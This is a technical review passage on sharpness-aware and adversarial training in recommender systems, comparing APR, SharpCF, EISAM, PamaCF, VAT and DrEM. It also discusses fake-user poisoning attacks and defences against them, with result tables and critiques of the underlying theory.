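SharpCF needs only one gradient per step, whereas APR needs two. The table compares recall among the top 20 items and time per epoch.

| Data | Recall@20, BPR | APR | SharpCF | Seconds per epoch, BPR | APR | SharpCF |
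|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 0.3025 | 0.3126 | 0.3179 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 0.1674 | 0.1784 | 0.1838 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0591 | 0.0673 | 0.0686 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.0366 | 0.0421 | 0.0451 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

On Gowalla, each epoch took 77% longer with APR than with BPR, but only 1.4% longer with SharpCF. Across recall and NDCG at two list lengths, SharpCF beat BPR by an average of 18.1% and APR by 6.82%. Its lead over APR was larger for NDCG@20 (5% to 11%) than for recall@20 (2% to 7%), so it improved the order of the list more than which items were on it.

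SharpCF is faster but uses more memory, because it has to store old scores. For Amazon-Book, three epochs of scores come to as many as 9 million numbers, about half the model's 18.5 million parameters. Chen and colleagues call this extra memory negligible.

These results support SharpCF as a training method more than they support the flatness explanation. A method with no adversary did better than APR, so finding the worst direction may not be necessary for better recommendations. Chen and colleagues suggest that SharpCF avoids saddle points, where minimax training can get stuck. But they did not compare SharpCF with other ways of slowing down late training, such as a lower learning rate or averaging the parameters over several epochs, which might work as well.

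They also shifted each trained model along a random direction and plotted the loss. BPR's curve was steeper than those of APR and SharpCF on all four datasets. But the loss along a random direction is weak evidence of the loss along the worst one. Embeddings with larger norms can also make a curve look flatter, and He and colleagues had found that APR increased the norms on two of three datasets.

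Both methods also improved results on Gowalla and Amazon-Book for the least popular group of items, those with fewer than 100 interactions. This group is too broad to test whether APR gains accuracy merely by favouring popular items. The average item has about 25 interactions on Gowalla and 33 on Amazon-Book, so an item in the group can be three or four times as popular as the average.

### The rescaling objection

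One argument for flat minima is that their parameters can be rounded coarsely without harm, so the model has a short description and is in that sense simple. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this idea to 1990s work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. It also notes the main objection, raised by Dinh and colleagues in 2017, that a model's flatness can change by any amount while its outputs stay the same.

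Rescaling can make a matrix factorization model look sharper without changing its recommendations, as in the two-weight network used to explain AWP's budget. Multiplying every user vector by 10 and dividing every item vector by 10 leaves every score unchanged. In the worked triplet, the gradient for the user's vector shrinks from 0.269 to 0.027, while the gradients for the two items grow to 2.69 each. APR's first-order penalty rises from 0.807ε to 5.41ε, so the model looks almost seven times as sharp.

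This freedom also lets the learner easily reduce the penalty. Multiplying the user vectors by 0.71 and dividing the item vectors by 0.71 lowers it by 6% without changing any prediction. The L2 regularizer restricts such changes because it penalises unbalanced vector lengths, but sharpness still depends on how the vectors are scaled, not only on the recommendations.

One response is to find a measure that ignores irrelevant changes. Opazo shows that a popular formula for the flatness of a classifier's last layer can easily fail to do this. Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises all the scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it can make the formula's value arbitrarily large. Even the common practice of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the value on average, compared with weights centred on zero. In 45 paired tests, the formula pushed identical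 predictors in different directions when they were written differently, and subtracting the average class vector first fixed this.

BPR has the same freedom, since adding one vector to every item embedding changes all of a user's scores by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect APR's penalty under its absolute budget, because the penalty depends only on the user's vector and the difference between the items. It would change a budget proportional to each item's length. If we add (3, 4) to every item, the length of the chosen item in the worked triplet grows from 1.28 to 6.28, and a 10% budget from 0.128 to 0.628. Anyone who uses relative budgets for item embeddings should therefore centre the embeddings first.

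### Whether flatness causes better predictions

Even if flatness is measured soundly, it might accompany good predictions without causing them. Harwani (2026) tested this in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, using small transformers that learned addition modulo 97 or 113. On such tasks, a network often memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking.

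Harwani trained the networks with SAM, with weight decay (which shrinks the weights, much like an L2 regularizer), with both, and with neither. With SAM alone, the networks reached much flatter solutions but still only memorised the training data. They learned the rule with weight decay alone, and adding SAM let them learn it in as little as a quarter of the epochs, or about half the computation, since SAM needs two gradients per step.

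A small theoretical example shows how this can happen. Two networks learn the product of the first two of d inputs, each either 1 or −1. One uses a separate neuron for each training example and outputs zero for every other input. The other uses four neurons, one for each combination of the two relevant inputs, and is correct on every input. With d = 10, 100 training examples and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, the two networks compare as follows.

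| | Memorising network | Network that learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Total curvature of the loss | 12 | 12 |
| Squared length of the weights | 9,200 | 16 |

Total curvature, the measure of flatness used here, does not distinguish the two, but weight decay strongly favours the second. Once weight decay has shrunk the weights enough, SAM can make a memorising solution unstable even though ordinary gradient descent would stay there.

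If recommenders behave the same way, APR should depend on the L2 regularizer, and raising λ without adjusting it could do harm. The evidence is mixed. Anelli and colleagues used no L2 regularizer in the LastFM experiment, and APR still beat BPR by 19%. The BPR baseline was weak, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the adversary helps only alongside weight decay.

Other researchers defend a causal role for flatness. As Harwani reports, Han and colleagues (2025) found that pushing a network towards sharper solutions delayed generalisation, and concluded that flatness is necessary for generalisation. But they used the formula that Opazo criticises. In long runs on CIFAR-10, Opazo found that regularising with flatness formulas could greatly reduce generalisation, and that the effect was reversible. The evidence that this regularisation specifically delays generalisation after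 memorisation was less consistent. Harwani's own runs included sharp solutions that generalised well, which counts against the claim that flatness is necessary.

Another possible explanation is that SAM generalizes better because it learns less noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, studied a two-layer image network on artificial data. In each example, one patch contains a signal that indicates the label, and the other patches contain random noise. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns to classify new examples well only if the signal's strength grows at least in proportion to the fourth root of the number of dimensions. If the signal is much weaker, SGD fits the training data, but its error on new data stays at least 10 percentage points above the unavoidable level. For SAM, a signal of roughly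 constant strength is enough. Increasing the number of dimensions from 10,000 to 100 million would raise the signal strength required for SGD tenfold but barely change the strength required for SAM.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM helps by stopping the network from learning noise early in training. They consider explanations based on curvature insufficient for networks whose loss has kinks, because curvature is undefined there. An effect confined to early training can't explain APR's gains, because APR starts only after BPR has mostly converged. The idea is attractive for recommenders, though, because their data contain many accidental clicks and regretted purchases.

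The newest theory has not settled why the game might improve recommendations on unseen data. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data by analyzing how much the trained model would change if one training example were removed. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, this bound does not grow with the number of parameters. For sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer and data that are easy enough to separate, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

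However, the main theorem requires a perturbation budget of at most 1/(ηT²), where η is the learning rate and T the number of training steps. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.00001, compared with the 0.05 often used for image networks. The theorem also allows a budget of zero, which is ordinary gradient descent, and its bound loosens as the budget grows. It therefore shows that SAM with a tiny budget generalises well under these conditions, but not that SAM generalises better than ordinary gradient descent. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain SAM's advantage.

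### SAM in recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Designers of recommenders have adopted SAM even though this dispute is unresolved. *Sharpness-aware Second-order Latent Factor Model for High-dimensional and Incomplete Data* (Wang, Bao and Wu, 2025) applies it to matrix factorization for explicit ratings. A single perturbation budget covers all the user and item vectors, and the learner chooses each step using both the gradient and the curvature of the loss.

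On Yelp ratings, the root mean square error was 0.98954, compared with 0.98994 for the better of two ordinary optimisers. On ML-1M it was 0.85487, compared with 0.85544. Both improvements are less than 0.1%. Training on Yelp took 8 epochs, down from at least 159, but each epoch required much more computation. Compared with SGD, total training time fell from 36.8 to 24.4 seconds on Yelp but rose from 34.2 to 44.3 seconds on ML-1M. The small gains in accuracy may come from the second-order optimiser rather than from SAM, because the comparison includes no second-order method without SAM.

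Federated recommendation is a more natural use for separate budgets. Each user's device keeps that user's history and embedding, and shares only updates to the item embeddings and the scoring function. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FedRecGEL, in which each device first perturbs and updates its user's embedding. The device then perturbs the shared parameters under a second budget and sends the resulting gradient to a server, which averages the gradients from many devices. Each device therefore computes its own worst case for the shared parameters from one user's data.

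The table gives NDCG@10 when the model ranks one held-out item among 99 others.

| Data | Best competing method | FedRecGEL | Without SAM on user vectors | Without SAM on shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 0.777 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.817 |
| Lastfm-2K | 0.723 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.723 |
| Amazon-Video | 0.405 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| QB-article | 0.329 | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.605 |

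On QB-article, a dataset of article clicks, FedRecGEL nearly doubled the best competing score. SAM can hardly be the main reason, because removing either half of it lowered the score by at most 0.02. Yu and colleagues do not report a version with both halves removed, which would show how much of the lead comes from the rest of the system. The 0.773 for FilmTrust must also be an error, because they report an NDCG@5 of 0.795 for the same version, and lengthening the list cannot lower NDCG when there is only one held-out item.

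The best budgets were usually between 0.02 and 0.2. When the budget for the shared parameters rose above 0.2, accuracy fell sharply on FilmTrust and Amazon-Video.

### More weight for rarely chosen items

Ordinary SAM minimises a loss dominated by popular items, so most of its protection may go to them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, changed this for recommenders built on language models, which read a user's recent items and generate the next one. Their method, EISAM (Efficient Item-wise Sharpness-Aware Minimization), minimises

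L(Θ) + λ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ_i f(f_i) [L_i(Θ + Δ) − L_i(Θ)],

where L_i is the average loss on examples whose correct answer is item i, and f_i is that item's share of all the examples. The weight is f(f_i) = (1 − f_i)^γ. With γ = 100, an item that makes up 1% of the examples has a weight of 0.37, and one that makes up 0.01% has a weight of 0.99.

All items share one perturbation, which follows the gradient of their weighted loss. This avoids a separate search for each item, but each step still needs three gradient computations: one to find the perturbation, one at the perturbed parameters and one for the remaining terms at the original parameters.

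Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight language model, in two recommender designs, BIGRec and TALLRec. They counted the most frequent 20% of items as popular and the rest as rare. The table gives NDCG@10 for BIGRec.

| Data | Items | Ordinary training | SAM | EISAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | Popular | 0.0437 | 0.0446 | 0.0440 |
| | Rare | 0.0128 | 0.0135 | 0.0160 |
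| Steam (video games) | Popular | 0.1255 | 0.1259 | 0.1262 |
| | Rare | 0.0314 | 0.0388 | 0.0411 |
| Amazon Digital Music | Popular | 0.0417 | 0.0428 | 0.0425 |
| | Rare | 0.0075 | 0.0081 | 0.0102 |

Across both designs, EISAM beat the best competing method by an average of 8.9% on rare items and 3.5% overall. Ordinary SAM was less reliable. With TALLRec, it lowered NDCG on rare items from 0.0058 to 0.0050 on the music data and from 0.0285 to 0.0283 on Steam.

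A simpler remedy is to give rare items more weight in the ordinary loss, without an adversary. This improved NDCG on rare items in all six comparisons but reduced overall NDCG in four. EISAM improved both in all six, which is good evidence that the weighted adversary provides a benefit beyond reweighting.

Despite the third gradient, an epoch on ML-1M took only 15% longer than with SAM, and an epoch on the other two datasets took about 2% longer. A version that ran SAM separately for groups of items took about four times as long as ordinary SAM.

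The theory behind EISAM is much weaker than the experiments. Its bound on the loss when all items are equally frequent multiplies the training objective by 2/(N f_min), where N is the number of items and f_min is the rarest item's share of the examples. In ML-1M, which has 3,883 items and 939,809 examples, this factor is about 97 if the rarest item appears five times. Zhang and colleagues also plotted flatter losses for rare items under EISAM, but the plots cannot show whether flatness or the extra weight on those items produced the gain.

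## From 2024: defence against fake users and budgets set per user

He and colleagues treated fake profiles as a separate problem from the one APR was meant to solve, and Anelli and colleagues said shifting the embeddings did not represent an intruder. Later researchers nevertheless adopted the same game as a defence against poisoning attacks. The reason, according to *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, is that fake users do their harm mainly by changing the embeddings the system learns, so a model that tolerates changed embeddings should also tolerate fake users.

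The approach is attractive because the defender needs no knowledge of the attack. The main alternative is to detect fake accounts and remove them or reduce their influence. Detectors usually depend on assumptions about how fake users behave, or on labelled examples of earlier attacks. They can miss new kinds of attack and mistake real users for fake ones.

### When a ball of radius ε covers the damage

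The argument works only if poisoning moves the embeddings by less than ε. A simple model shows when that is likely. Suppose an item's vector is the average of the vectors of the users who chose it. If k real users have the average vector v and m fake users have the average vector f, the fake users move the item's vector by

[m/(k + m)] × ‖f − v‖.

The Gowalla data in the 2024 paper have 29,858 users, so an attacker with a budget of 1% controls 299 fake accounts. The next table covers the case where all 299 accounts choose the target item and the distance between f and v is 2.

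| Real users who chose the item | Share of the average that is fake | Shift of the item's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 1.85 |
| 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 9% | 0.18 |

APR's usual budget of 0.5 covers only the last case. The item would need about 900 real users for its vector to stay within the ball, but the average item in these data has 25. BPR does not literally average its users' vectors, but it also learns an obscure item's vector from little real data, so an attacker who promotes such an item can easily move its vector outside the ball.

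The distance also depends on how the platform retrains. If it starts from the existing embeddings, the old and new vectors are comparable. If it starts from new random numbers, two models can give the same recommendations with completely different vectors, so the distance between them is a poor measure of the attack's effect.

The defender also trains on data that already contain the fake users, and the BPR loss treats their choices as correct. In a fake user's triplet, the game's adversary lowers the target item's score, and the learner responds by raising it. The game helps only in triplets where the target is the item a real user did not choose. There the adversary raises the target's score for that user, as a real attacker would, and the learner responds by lowering it.

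On Gowalla, uniform sampling would draw each item as the unchosen one about 20 times per pass through the real users' training data. The fake users would make the target the chosen item 299 times. Anelli and colleagues identified the same imbalance as a cause of popularity bias, though here fake users create the popularity. APR enlarges the updates in both groups of triplets, so it could make the attack more effective.

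### A recommender with one item

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* offers a theory of why the game should help anyway. It analyses a recommender with a single item, which each of n users likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). Each user's vector u starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean rū and variance σ² in every dimension, where ū is a fixed vector. The item's vector v starts as the average of ru over all users. The model predicts that a user likes the item if u·v is positive.

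The loss is the sum of −r(u·v), which has no sigmoid and can fall without limit. One epoch of ordinary training changes a user's vector to

u + ηrv,

where η is the learning rate. The item's vector changes only in length, so it has no effect on the predicted sign.

The first theorem compares two models after the same number of ordinary training epochs. One then trains for another epoch on the ordinary loss, and the other on the ordinary loss plus λ times the perturbed loss. The second has a lower probability of predicting the user's rating wrongly, provided that ‖ū‖ is much larger than σ and

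ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖)/(ηλ).

The second theorem gives the same result when fake users have distorted the item's starting vector.

The limit on ε is very loose. With η = 0.01, λ = 1 and both vectors of length 2, the condition allows any ε up to 200. He et al. found that recommendations worsened sharply when ε rose above 1, so the condition does not show where the game fails in practice.

### The effect of the larger step

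Under the combined loss, the user's new vector is

(1 − ηλε/‖u‖)u + η(1 + λ)rv.

The perturbation appears only in the first term, where it shortens the old vector. The factor 1 + λ in the second term comes from adding another copy of the loss and would be there even if ε were 0. The proof only requires the second term to grow relative to the first, and the extra loss is enough for that without an adversary. The theorem therefore compares a small training step with a larger one.

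Suppose a user likes the item, but her vector is (−0.03, 2) and the item's is (2, 0), so the model wrongly predicts a dislike. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the updates give these results:

| Update | User's new vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, η = 0.01 | (−0.0100, 2.000) | Wrong |
| Ordinary loss, η = 0.02 | (0.0100, 2.000) | Correct |
| Ordinary plus perturbed loss, η = 0.01 | (0.0101, 1.995) | Correct |

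Doubling the learning rate corrects the prediction just as well, as in the worked BPR triplet, where one APR step matched a BPR step with twice the learning rate.

In this model, the adversary only shrinks the users' vectors. It shortens the old vector by ηλε, here 0.005, so the new information counts for slightly more. An L2 regularizer with a strength of 0.125 would shorten this vector by the same amount.

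The theorem also concerns fitting known ratings, not predicting new ones. The update uses the user's rating r, and the error is the probability of getting that same rating wrong. A recommender could fit its training data faster and still recommend badly. Faster fitting is almost the opposite of what He and colleagues wanted from APR, which they introduced to limit overfitting.

Similar objections apply to the theorem about poisoned data. It sets no limit on the number of fake users, so it holds even if they reverse the direction of the item's vector. It still holds then because each real user's vector moves to fit the distorted item. The theorem shows that a larger step fits real users' ratings faster under attack, but not that fewer people see the item the attacker is promoting.

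Two further theorems place upper and lower bounds on how much one more epoch reduces the error. The researchers conclude that ε should be as large as its limit allows, because both bounds rise with

(1 + λ)/(‖u‖ − ηλε).

At the limit, however, the adversary removes the user's entire old vector, leaving only η(1 + λ)rv. This remaining vector always gives the right answer when there is only one item, but in a real recommender, removing the old vector would erase what the system had learned about the user's tastes. The conclusion is also based on a constant length for the item's vector, but a larger ε shortens that vector too.

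### PamaCF: a budget based on the user's vector

The researchers inferred from this theory that users with longer vectors can tolerate larger perturbations. They tested this on five Gowalla users whose vector lengths ranged from 2.09 to 11.9. As ε increased, each user's recommendations improved up to a point and then got worse. Five users are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that one budget may not suit everyone.

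Their method, Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering (PamaCF), gives user u the budget

ε_u = ρ · σ((‖u‖ − a)/a),

where σ is the sigmoid function, a is the average length of all the users' vectors, and ρ sets the overall scale. The two item vectors in a triplet receive the same budget as the user. The perturbation is otherwise the fast gradient step that APR uses.

The table shows the formula applied to the users with the shortest and longest of the five vectors, with ρ = 0.9 and a = 6.27, the average of the five lengths.

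| Length of user's vector | PamaCF budget | Share of the vector's length | Share under APR with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 0.31 | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| 11.9 | 0.64 | 5.4% | 4.2% |

PamaCF gives the second user about twice the budget of the first, but her vector is almost six times as long, so the perturbation is smaller relative to its length. The sigmoid keeps the differences between budgets modest. A user with a vector close to zero gets 0.27ρ, one with a vector of average length gets 0.5ρ, and one with a vector twice that length gets 0.73ρ.

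An average user's budget is therefore 0.45 when ρ is 0.9, slightly below APR's usual 0.5. The researchers compare the best ρ directly with the best ε for APR and conclude that PamaCF supports larger perturbations. This comparison is misleading because the formula roughly halves ρ before the adversary uses it.

Like APR, PamaCF has a problem with scale that AWP's layer-wise budgets avoid. Each user's budget depends on the length of their embedding relative to the average, so doubling the length of every embedding leaves the budgets unchanged.

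### Results by type of attack

The researchers tested PamaCF on Gowalla, the Yelp2018 business data and MIND, a set of news-reading records. The attacker had a budget of 1% and promoted five unpopular items, none of which appeared in any real user's top 50 before the attack. There were four kinds of attack:

- In a random attack, fake users choose the target items and other items at random.
- In a bandwagon attack, they choose the target items and popular items.
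- The DP attack chooses fake interactions by optimisation and aims at deep-learning recommenders.
- The Rev attack also optimises the interactions, by predicting how the recommender will change when it retrains on them.

For matrix factorization, the table gives the average percentage of real users who had a target item in their top 50. The last column compares PamaCF with the best alternative, counting no defence as one of the alternatives. The Rev attack needed too much memory to run on MIND.

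| Data | Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF | PamaCF against best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% | −53% |
| | Bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% | −46% |
| | DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% | −36% |
| | Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% | −61% |
| Yelp2018 | Random | 0.035% | 0.012% | 0.010% | −14% |
| | Bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.028% | −50% |
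| | DP | 0.223% | 0.185% | 0.135% | −27% |
| | Rev | 0.153% | 0.098% | 0.045% | −54% |
| MIND | Random | 0.032% | 0.083% | 0.012% | −40% |
| | Bandwagon | 0.169% | 0.068% | 0.016% | −60% |
| | DP | 0.023% | 0.008% | 0.000% | −95% |

PamaCF did best in every row, with an average lead of 36% for random attacks and between 52% and 58% for the other three. The paper's introduction gives an overall reduction in attack success of 44.92%, while its results section gives 49.92% for this measure and 43.73% for one that also counts the target's position. A simple average of the eleven rows is 49%.

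These relative reductions are large, but the numbers of users affected are small. The random attack on Gowalla put a target item in front of about 44 real users, fewer than the number of fake accounts, and PamaCF reduced this to about 21. PamaCF also reduced the success of stronger attacks. When LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along a graph of users and items, replaced matrix factorization, the Rev attack reached 0.718% of Gowalla users without a defence and 0.336% with PamaCF.

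The results for APR are much less consistent. Against three of the four attacks on Gowalla, it did worse than no defence, although the differences were smaller than the variation between APR's runs. On MIND it clearly made the random attack more effective, raising the target's reach from 0.032% to 0.083%. A uniform parameter perturbation is therefore not a dependable defence against fake users.

SharpCF, which trains without an adversary, did worse still. On Gowalla, it improved recall on clean data by 16%, but every attack reached more users than without a defence. The DP attack, for instance, reached 0.303% of users, up from 0.201%. On Yelp2018, SharpCF barely affected the attacks. So a training method can improve recommendations without protecting against poisoning.

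APR differs from PamaCF mainly in giving every user the same budget, so it is a useful control for the effect of personal budgets. But comparing the two cannot show that budgets should depend on vector length. A better test would assign PamaCF's budgets to users at random. The paper also does not report how long the fake users' vectors are. If they are shorter than real users' vectors, PamaCF perturbs the fake users' triplets less and enlarges their updates less, which might explain its advantage over APR.

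### Recommendation quality

PamaCF raised recall among the top 20 items by 13.84% and NDCG by 22.04% over undefended matrix factorization. Both figures are averages over the three datasets, with and without attacks. Recall on clean data shows that most of the gain comes from adversarial training in general rather than the personal budgets.

| Data | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 11.35% | 13.06% | 13.48% |
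| Yelp2018 | 3.76% | 4.09% | 4.18% |
| MIND | 1.20% | 1.22% | 1.30% |

Personal budgets raised APR's recall by 2% to 3% on Gowalla and Yelp2018, and by about 7% on MIND. The weak BPR baseline on Gowalla probably inflates the gain there. With two other recommenders on the same data, PamaCF improved clean recall over the undefended model by only 5% for LightGCN and 3% for NeuMF.

PamaCF reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy, whereas the feature-based defence UAT-MC made every model tested less accurate. The detection method GraphRfi also reduced clean recall on Gowalla from 11.35% to 10.43%, probably because it misclassified some real users as fake.

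### VAT: a budget based on how well the model fits a user

Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), published by the same research group in 2024, instead estimates how vulnerable each user is from how closely the model fits her training data, and gives more vulnerable users larger perturbations. The idea is that a model that closely fits a user's record also picks up more of what the fake users have added to the data. VAT addresses the problem, described in *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that a single budget may be too large for users who are already safe and too small for those who need protection.

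PamaCF asks how much perturbation a user can tolerate, while VAT asks how much protection she needs. The two rules often agree, because a longer user vector tends to produce larger score margins and therefore a better fit. But they can also disagree, as in this example with one triplet per user:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of user's vector | 2 | 4 |
| Score margin | 5 | 1 |
| Factor 1 − σ(margin) | 0.0067 | 0.269 |
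| Larger budget under PamaCF | | Yes |
| Larger budget under VAT | Yes | |

PamaCF's own theory favours user A here. When the researchers extended their analysis to many items, the limit on a user's budget became

‖u‖ / (ηλ Σ(1 − σ(m))),

where the sum runs over the user's triplets and m is each triplet's score margin. A good fit makes the sum small and the limit high. User A's limit is about 20 times user B's, even though her vector is half as long. PamaCF's formula keeps only the length of the vector and leaves out the sum, which measures fit.

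A rule that used both quantities would follow the theory more closely, but the theory has flaws, so this is only a weak reason to prefer such a rule. An experiment would be more informative, but the PamaCF paper leaves VAT out of its comparison of defences.

### Budgets for positions and for measured errors

Sequential recommenders predict a user's next item from her earlier ones and their order, so earlier items can affect more predictions. In a history of five items, the first can influence four later predictions, while the fourth can influence only one. CascadeAT scales its perturbations to account for this difference. It therefore varies the budget within one user's history, whereas PamaCF and VAT vary it from user to user.

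Huang and colleagues criticise global budgets more broadly. They work on short-video recommendation at the Chinese company Kuaishou, where one model predicts how likely a user is to like, follow or comment, and a second combines these predictions into a ranking. The predictions are more reliable for some videos than others, so the same amount of noise would be too much for one and too little for another. They also object that methods such as APR and VAT smooth the loss without modelling the errors that really occur.

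DrEM estimates the size of the errors for each video from the gap between predicted and observed behaviour. It then adds random noise of that size to the second model's inputs during training. For a predicted like rate of 10%, a typical error might range from 9.1% to 10.9% for a well-understood video, and from 6.3% to 15.5% for a less certain one. The second model learns to keep its ranking stable under this noise, except for pairs of videos whose predicted order the noise reverses.

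DrEM draws its noise at random, so it is not a minimax game, and it perturbs inputs rather than parameters. But its criticism also applies to defences against fake users. PamaCF bases its budget on the length of a user's vector, not on how far poisoning moves that vector. A defender could measure that movement by adding simulated fake users, retraining from the same starting point and recording how far each embedding shifts. In the averaging model above, budgets set this way would be largest for obscure items, which PamaCF does not treat separately.

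### Attackers can use worst-case parameters too

The attacks in the PamaCF experiments did not adapt to the defence. Attackers usually cannot see a platform's model, so they design their fake users against a substitute model and hope the attack transfers to the real one. Xie, Yang and colleagues (*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, 2026) found that such attacks often fit the substitute too closely. They improved transfer by using the idea behind SAM. They looked for nearby parameters of the substitute at which the attack worked worst, and designed the fake data to succeed there as well.

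Here the attacker uses the minimax game, choosing fake data where a learner would normally adjust parameters. The adversary inside the game represents the attacker's uncertainty about the platform's model.

In one test on film ratings, the platform used BPR and the attacker's substitute model used a different kind of matrix factorization. Before the attack, 2.9% of users had at least one target item in their top 20. A standard attack raised this to 3.3%, and the worst-case version raised it to 4.3%, reaching 30% more users than the standard attack. On the substitute itself, the worst-case version reached only 5% more users, so most of the benefit came from better transfer to the platform's model.

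Xie and colleagues also tested three defences: PamaCF, a detector, and a method that adds the defender's own fake users to the training data. PamaCF was the most effective against the worst-case attacks in all six comparisons, but it reduced the share of users who saw a target item by only 11% to 19%. With PamaCF, a worst-case attack on BPR still reached 1.46% of users' top-ten lists, compared with 1.25% for the standard version of the same attack with no defence.

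These percentages can't be compared directly with the reductions of about half in PamaCF's own tests. Xie and colleagues chose their target items at random, and some users would have been recommended them without any attack. A defence can't be expected to remove those recommendations, so the percentages understate how much of the attack's effect PamaCF prevented.

The theory behind the attack, like the theory of the defence, relies on a doubtful assumption about distance. It assumes the platform's parameters lie within ε of the substitute's because both models learn from the same data. But reversing the sign of every embedding moves the parameters a long way and leaves all scores unchanged. The experiments also used a budget of 0.05 for all parameters together, which would move each vector by only about 0.0005 if spread evenly. Independently trained models are very unlikely to be that close.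 The search for worst-case parameters probably helps for another reason, perhaps by making the fake data depend less on the details of one model.

Success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure, as was already clear from image classifiers trained against one-step attacks. A fair test of PamaCF or VAT would let the attacker design fake users against a substitute model trained with the same defence. The worst-case attack may also be harder to detect. In a plot of LightGCN's user vectors, the standard attack's fake users formed tight clusters, while the worst-case attack's were scattered among the real users.
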